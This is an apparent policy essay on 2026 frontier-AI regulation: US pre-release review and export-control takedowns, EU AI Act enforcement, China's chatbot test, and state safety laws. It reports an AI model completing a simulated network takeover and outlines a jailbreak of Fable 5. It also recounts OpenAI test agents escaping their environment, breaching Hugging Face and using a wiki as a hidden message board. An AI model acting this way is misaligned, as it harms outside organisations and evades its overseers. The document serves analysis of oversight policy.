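
Biden's division of labour was better designed than its replacement because it gave security agencies the questions that require classified information and a civilian body the rest. It would have been stronger if it had barred officials who test a model for danger from also buying or using it, and required that a congressional committee with the necessary clearances see the full results.

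## From test results to control over release: the United States in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected organisations. President Trump's administration had promised developers fewer rules, but by the end of June he had signed an order creating a government review for such models, the Commerce Department had forced two newer Anthropic models offline, and White House officials had asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models.

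### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic (2026) said its new model showed a "striking leap" on many benchmarks over its previous frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also started Project Glasswing, which uses the model to secure important software, and committed more than $100 million to the project.

Developers have commercial reasons to call their products powerful, so an outside test was valuable. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test, one of which was a set of capture-the-flag exercises at four levels of difficulty. On the two harder levels, the institute ran each task five times and allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

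The other test used AISI's cyber ranges. The range called The Last Ones requires a 32-step attack, from exploring a company's network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, so the average number of steps is probably better evidence of progress. The range also had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial systems. But it got stuck on the ordinary office computers in that range, so the failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack the industrial equipment.

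Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating because, as Epoch AI relays their argument, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks and its release did not cause a catastrophe. AISI's results partly support them, because GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, since attackers need time to adopt a new tool and victims may not notice a break-in for months. If two companies reached this level within weeks of each other, Anthropic's caution could not have contained the ability for long, which is a better argument for a government process covering every developer than for ignoring the problem.

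### Executive Order 14409

By early May, the White House was considering a safety review for new models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) pointed out that many of the ideas had been in the Biden order that Trump revoked. Officials also wanted to use Mythos and were looking for a way around the administration's ban on agencies using Anthropic's products. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). A draft order in May would have given the government 90 days with each model.

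Trump signed the final version on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) introduces the "covered frontier model", a model whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary process with these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. Agencies assess the model's cyber abilities with a classified benchmark.
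3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model. The order doesn't limit how long they can have it before its public release, so the public might wait much longer than a month.

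Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't work out whether its model will qualify. The benchmark covers only cyberattacks, so a model that could help a novice make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Civilian testers have a small role. The agencies designing the process must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, but only as one of several offices.

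The order's section on frontier models ends by disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but ten days later the government took two models off the market.

### Nineteen days offline

On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5, a similar model with added safeguards, for the general public, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It had ninety minutes to do so, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing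 by a nonprofit that is suing for records about the government's new role.

The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic thought the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting around its safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, AISI, the US government and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

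Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, and that recalling a model over one of them would halt almost all releases if the government applied the same standard to every company. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested, which supports the first claim. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, and the government has not published its own account. Requests to find and fix flaws are also hard to police, because a defender and an attacker can ask for the same thing and the model usually can't identify which of them owns the program.

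Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for a limited set of trusted partners. Agencies chose the partners but did not publish their names or the selection criteria. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

### Rival accounts of the motive

An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. In the official's account, the model had to stay locked down until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. The report of a jailbreak apparently came from Amazon.

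Others suspected that the export controls were motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The company had insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a "supply chain risk". In late August a federal judge in California ruled that this label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not reflect a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The ruling did not cover the export controls, so it makes a similar motive at the Commerce Department more believable but does not prove it.

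Two weeks after the directive, the administration also restricted the next model from OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, so officials' concerns probably went beyond their dislike of Anthropic. Their interest in using Mythos suggests that they took its abilities seriously. But OpenAI received a request and had time to plan, while Anthropic received a legal order on a Friday evening. If Anthropic had already refused a request, the official's account would explain the difference. Most likely, officials were truly alarmed, and their bad relationship with Anthropic made the response harsher.

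### The staged release of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's story about Anthropic, unless the request to Anthropic came after Fable 5 went on sale.

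OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned to launch it to everyone. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

The process ordered on 2 June did not yet exist, so officials were making these decisions without finished rules. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says that roughly 100 organisations had approved access and that the government had published no eligibility criteria. Access matters commercially as well as for security, because a bank on the list could use the new model to repair its systems or work faster while a rival had to wait.

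### A framework that nobody outside can read

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary assessments of what a model could do in a cyberattack. On 3 August, a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean the government would "broadcast" it to everyone. Selected AI companies had already seen it.

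According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), one known provision states that nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release. The framework depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government, so Chinese developers have little reason to take part. If Chinese open-weight models stay four to eight months behind the American frontier, as AISI and CAISI have estimated, reviewing American models mainly gives defenders some extra months to fix their systems, which is still worthwhile if they use the time.

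On 7 August, Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of participants, but not the classified benchmark. It sued four agencies on 1 September. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The exemptions the government claimed for that document include one for classified information, although the official had called the framework unclassified in August. Part of the document may be classified, or someone may have classified it later, but the government has not publicly explained the discrepancy.

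In its complaint, Protect Democracy contrasts this secrecy with the response to an attack in July. Models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, had published their own analysis. They found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part. Outsiders therefore know far more about OpenAI's failure than about the review meant to catch dangerous models.

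The attack also exposes a weakness in any review that happens just before release. OpenAI was still testing these models internally when they did the damage. The government might not yet have seen them at that stage, so even a thorough 30-day review could start too late.

### Fewer public results

In June the administration also limited what CAISI could publish. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new executive order. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported this, citing unnamed sources. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the Commerce Department had already removed a web page about CAISI's May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

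Members of both parties objected. In a letter published on 30 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish its research, which he thought helped American developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked for the reasons behind the block and the removal of CAISI's leaders. He was particularly concerned that the centre was not publishing its findings on how Chinese models manipulate content (Khanna, 2026).

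Since the pause began, NIST has still posted items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two open-weight models from Z.ai. Outsiders need official findings much more for unreleased American models, which few people other than the developer and the government can test.

AISI also temporarily lost access in September, after the White House asked developers to let US agencies review new models first. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its position, which *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) presents as a softer American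 line on international safety work.

The executive order gives the government access before "other trusted partners" but does not specify whether an allied government's testers count as partners. The answer affects the public as well as the British government, because AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview was among the best public evidence about the model. If AISI had lost its access in April, Congress and the public would have had to rely more heavily on Anthropic's own description.

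### Is it a licensing system?

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | New models for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month (2026) | June | June | September |
| Who acted | Commerce Department | Two White House offices | White House |
| Form | Legal order | Request | Request |
| Effect | No access for any customer at first | Access only for approved partners | No British testing before US review |
| Duration | 19 days | About two weeks | 17 days |

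Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that steps like these add up to licensing even though no single one creates it. He points out that officials now decide what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI may have agreed freely to delay GPT-5.6, but the government had just switched off a competitor's products. Conner warns that a president could use this power to favour a political party or a company in which his family had invested. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether developers could share them with foreign governments.

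The best test of whether a scheme is voluntary is what happens to a company that refuses. The only possible example is Anthropic, which, if the official's account is right, refused to pause and lost both models three days after their launch. One case does not establish a practice, but other developers would be unwise to ignore it. "De facto licensing" is therefore a fair description of the incentives but a less accurate one of the procedure, because a real licensing system would normally have published conditions and a way to appeal.

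Supporters of the administration's actions can point to the danger, since AISI had watched a model take over a simulated company network. They can also point out that the government could use export controls within hours. Even critics accept part of this defence. Conner says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. De Mooy considers review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have long reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses. The defence is stronger for GPT-5.6, whose launch officials delayed before anyone depended on it, than for Fable 5, which was already in use. The public evidence of a jailbreak in Fable 5 is also thin.

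A third group wants the government to have this power, but under a law. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Transformer calls the present system the "worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and acts after customers have started using a model. De Mooy says a proper process would need, among other things, a maximum review period, release by default when that period ends, written reasons for any restriction and a right of appeal. The testing methods could stay secret. Export rules for encryption, for example, long used published key lengths, so companies knew when the rules applied to them even though the government kept its assessment methods classified.

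Opponents argue that the government should not vet models at all. The James Madison Institute warns that an administration that controls a developer's access to revenue can demand concessions, including over what models may say, and compares this to the Chinese government's veto over AI products. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors abroad.

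The worry about speech is serious, because an unpublished process would make such pressure hard to detect. The worry about China is easier to measure, since a 30-day delay is about an eighth of an eight-month lead, or a quarter of a four-month one. Delays to successive models don't accumulate, because the developer can work on the next model while the current one waits, so each arrives only a month late. The larger commercial cost probably comes from uncertainty, because a foreign hospital choosing an AI supplier now has to consider that Washington could cut off an American model in an evening.

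### The legal basis

The June directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell a particular company, confidentially, that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several difficulties with using such a letter for this purpose.

The regulation cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals and did not explain what military intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The department also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This law gives it broader power, but still only over exports.

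The central question is whether a person who uses Fable 5 has received an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of the model's parameters would probably qualify. An ordinary user gets answers to questions but never sees the parameters or the code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

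The government could reply that users can extract a model's abilities by distillation, training another model on its answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese developers do this. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can recover the source code from it. If sharing object code is not a controlled release despite that possibility, a chatbot's answer probably shouldn't be one just because distillation is possible. The legal case for the directive was therefore strongest for Anthropic's foreign employees who handled the parameters, and much weaker for hundreds of millions of users.

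The directive is legally compatible with the June executive order, although Conner sees it as a stark contradiction. The order's disclaimer applies only to its own section on frontier models, and a later section preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. The disclaimer therefore did not guarantee that developers could release models freely.

The disclaimer may also have given up little power. Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped him. Courts give less protection against short or informal restrictions. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later. OpenAI had agreed to its delay, which left a court even less to examine.

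### Separating the standard from the decision

The order itself creates a weakness that would remain even if the process were lawful and public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models exceed it. If the benchmark contained a faulty task that made every model look more dangerous, the people best placed to notice would be the ones who designed it, and nobody outside would have a chance to correct them.

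The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint independent assessors from the research centres that the federal government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies involved. Because their outside work is restricted, they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision, as they do when the government approves cloud services for its own use.

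Under the proposal, NIST would also publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company might qualify because it runs equipment that attackers could target, and published criteria would help a small utility decide whether to apply. Publishing them requires no new testing staff and discloses nothing about the classified benchmark, so the administration has little reason to wait.

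The independent assessors would be an improvement, but they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of these centres' work. An assessor could catch a faulty task but not feel free to report that the NSA was exaggerating a risk, or playing one down because it wanted to use the model. Letting the assessors report directly to Congress would help. Unless developers brought them in during training, they would also have to fit their work into the 30 days, which is little time for a model that needs weeks of elicitation.

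## How legislators extended AI law from uses to models

In June 2026 the US federal government controlled the release of frontier models through an export letter and a request, neither of which followed published criteria. Legislators elsewhere had already written public rules, with three different designs. The EU puts duties on whoever develops a general-purpose model, whatever customers later do with it. China requires a company to pass a content test before it offers a chatbot to the public. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents.

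| | EU | China | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | General-purpose model on the EU market, with extra duties for systemic risk | Public service that could influence opinion | Training compute, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
| Main duty | Document the model; assess and reduce systemic risks | Pass a content test and file with the regulator | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents | Much the same as California |
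| Who checks | The Commission's AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China | State attorney general, mostly afterwards | Attorney general and a new state office |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the other rules already apply.

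### Rewriting the AI Act

The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, adopted its version of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. The Council tried to fit general-purpose AI into a law organised by use. Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022) explains that the high-risk rules would not apply directly to such systems. The Commission would decide how to adapt the rules after a detailed impact assessment. A developer could escape these duties by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith. A company like OpenAI might therefore have avoided them by prohibiting uses such as sorting asylum applications.

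The European Parliament went much further on 14 June 2023, when it voted for a separate article on foundation models. The article would have required every developer to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, with help from independent experts. Developers would also have had to check their training data, limit energy use, and register their models in an EU database. Those making generative models would have had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. Parliament set no minimum model size, so a university that released a small language model could have faced many of the same duties as Google.

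Negotiators for the Council, Parliament and Commission then moved toward stricter rules for only the more powerful models. The plan nearly collapsed in November 2023. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes how Germany, France and Italy, under pressure from their own AI companies, turned against comprehensive regulation of foundation models. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were building such models and hoped to catch up with American rivals.

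France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct, at first without penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Developers would publish data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies and the intended uses, as Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports. Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* gives their main argument, that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself.

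That argument is good for asylum software, where the harm depends on the decision the software influences. It is much weaker for a model that can break into computer networks, because an attacker can use the model directly, without anyone first building a high-risk product. On 28 November, a group of AI experts warned the German government in a letter that dropping foundation models from the law would be a historic failure.

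The Commission offered a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the duties, and the negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after three days of talks. All general-purpose models would have transparency duties, and only those with systemic risk would need risk assessments. The three governments failed to keep binding rules out of the law, but they got a code that companies could help write. Parliament gave up its requirement of a risk assessment for every foundation model.

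### Duties for all models and for the riskiest

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

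Models with systemic risk, which the law identifies mainly by a compute threshold, come with four more duties:

- Evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay.
- Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

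These duties are broad enough that two companies could reasonably disagree about what counts as an adequate test. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, fills in much of the detail. It came out on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

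A company that signs the safety chapter must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit, and adds safeguards if the model exceeds it. If the safeguards aren't enough, the company must not release the model. It sends the AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, and normally must bring in outside evaluators.

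The code also defines "without undue delay." After learning that a model was involved in an incident, a company has two days to report serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

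Meta's complaint has some basis, because the Act doesn't mention a five-day limit or a list of four risks. But with fewer details, companies would have had to interpret phrases such as "undue delay", which are hardly more certain. A company can also choose another method and defend it to the AI Office.

### The first use of the EU's powers

The Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and order a developer to reduce a risk or take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company for misleading answers or for refusing access (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with annual sales below €500 million. For larger companies it is 3% of annual sales, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

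The European Commission normally holds talks with a developer before ordering it to act. The developer can offer commitments during these talks, and the Commission can make them binding. A further regulation, summarised in the Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August. It covers how developers must provide access to their models, how the Commission selects independent experts, and how companies can defend themselves.

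Mätzler notes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Many developers had published little or nothing about their training data a year after the duty to do so began.

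The harder cases involve AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. The company filed an incident report about the wiki, but the Commission would not disclose when the report arrived. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. If using the wiki counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company may have missed the code's five-day limit for reporting it.

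On 11 September a Commission spokesman warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

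By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, it was still assessing the companies' replies. It has not yet fined a company under these powers or taken a model off the market.

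The investigations may fail because the Act may not cover a model that escapes from a test, a question that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised in October. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this puts both incidents outside the Act.

The Commission could reply in two ways. The first is that the exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as something a developer does on purpose to gather data, so an accident fits the definition poorly. The second, better reply is that developers must assess systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. Stanciuc's account suggests that officials are thinking along these lines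 and may treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. A court would then have to decide how a duty that covers development fits with an exclusion that also covers it.

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, the Commission also could not yet fine developers of general-purpose models, although those developers' duties had applied for almost a year.

The Commission also has few people to do the work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Earlier in the year, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The office can call on the 60 independent experts described in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can alert it to systemic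 risks, and they held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both.

Legislators have meanwhile delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, which were the core of the 2021 draft. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved their start to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as machinery. The duties for general-purpose models, which the 2021 draft did not contain, are therefore in force before most of what the Commission first proposed.

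### China's test for public chatbots

China acted faster. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued interim measures on generative AI with six other agencies on 10 July 2023. The measures took effect that August. An April draft would have required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee. The final version instead requires effective steps to improve accuracy.

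The measures apply to services offered to the public in China, but not to research or internal use. Content must reflect "core socialist values" and must not, for example, encourage people to overthrow the state. A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes almost any public chatbot, needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The developer tests the model or hires someone to test it, then submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials run their own tests before the national office decides. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

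A technical document from February 2024, TC260-003, quantified these broad aims. Of the 31 risks it lists, eight concern core socialist values, nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongdoing, the rights of individuals, and accuracy in sensitive services such as medical advice. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced it in November 2025 and kept the main features of the test. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

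| What the developer checks | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | Not applicable | 4,000 items | At least 98% acceptable |
| Training data, searched by software | Not applicable | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions on all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
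| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Suppose a company tests a chatbot and gets these results:

- It gives acceptable answers to 930 of 1,000 risk questions. That is 93%, a pass.
- It refuses 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse. That is 96%, also a pass.
- It refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer. That is 7%, a fail.

The chatbot fails overall because it has to meet every requirement. To pass, it must refuse at least six fewer ordinary questions. If the company simply loosens the filter, the chatbot may also start answering forbidden questions, and answering more than three additional ones would put it below 95%.

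Chance also affects the result. A chatbot that wrongly refuses 4% of ordinary questions in the long run is good enough, but about one time in seven it would refuse more than 15 in a sample of 300. A larger problem is that the developer writes the question bank and could choose questions it knows the model handles well. This is presumably one reason officials also run their own tests.

Content control is a major purpose of the test. A chatbot must answer questions about subjects that include China's political system, history, culture and national heroes, so a developer cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject. The regulator wants a chatbot that will discuss the political system in an approved way. All 17 risks that the refusal questions must cover come from the lists on socialist values and discrimination.

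None of the 31 risks is specifically about hacking or biological weapons. A few such questions might appear under terrorism or national security, but a model could give good advice on growing a pathogen and still pass. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives but were easy to jailbreak, which fits this pattern. However, CAISI tested models that anyone can download, and DeepSeek may add filters to the chatbot it runs in China.

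Chinese officials have begun to pay attention to frontier risks. The 2024 document told developers to watch for models that could deceive people or copy themselves, and for uses such as writing malware or making biological and chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass rates for these risks. In September 2025, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework discussed loss of control and weapons knowledge in more detail, but it is guidance. An amended cybersecurity law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks without setting a test for them. The regulator could fairly easily add a few hundred questions on pathogens and hacking to the existing exam, and it can already keep a chatbot that fails off the market.

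### California's veto and what replaced it

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an independent auditor every year. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could have sought penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, and up to 30% for later violations.

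OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, partly because they feared liability for what other people did with their models. Developers of open-weight models were particularly worried because they cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. The final text required a shutdown only for copies the developer controlled, which addressed much of this concern. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

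Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although small specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. His argument was close to the position France, Germany and Italy had taken the year before. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold. Model size was therefore probably less of an obstacle than SB 1047's requirements for developers.

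The month he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of frontier AI policy. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill. In the resulting report, Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any bill but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. They called for developers to publish more about their safety practices and testing, for legal protection of whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and for a system to report harm after release.

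SB 53 adopted the publication, whistleblower and reporting ideas. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessment when they release a new model. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life.

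The law requires little verification. It doesn't require an independent audit, and no official has to approve a framework or test a model. It also drops SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. An earlier version had also included annual outside audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite much of it to follow California's law. The rewrite removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and a new office in the state's financial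 regulator will oversee developers.

### What a published framework is worth

Both state laws depend on documents that companies write about themselves, and the EU's code partly does too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%.

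Low scores are unsurprising when the standard comes from industries with decades of experience. The assessment also measured what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a short document would have scored badly. The companies' wording is more worrying. Most wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Several measured risk against what competitors had already released, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its promise. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

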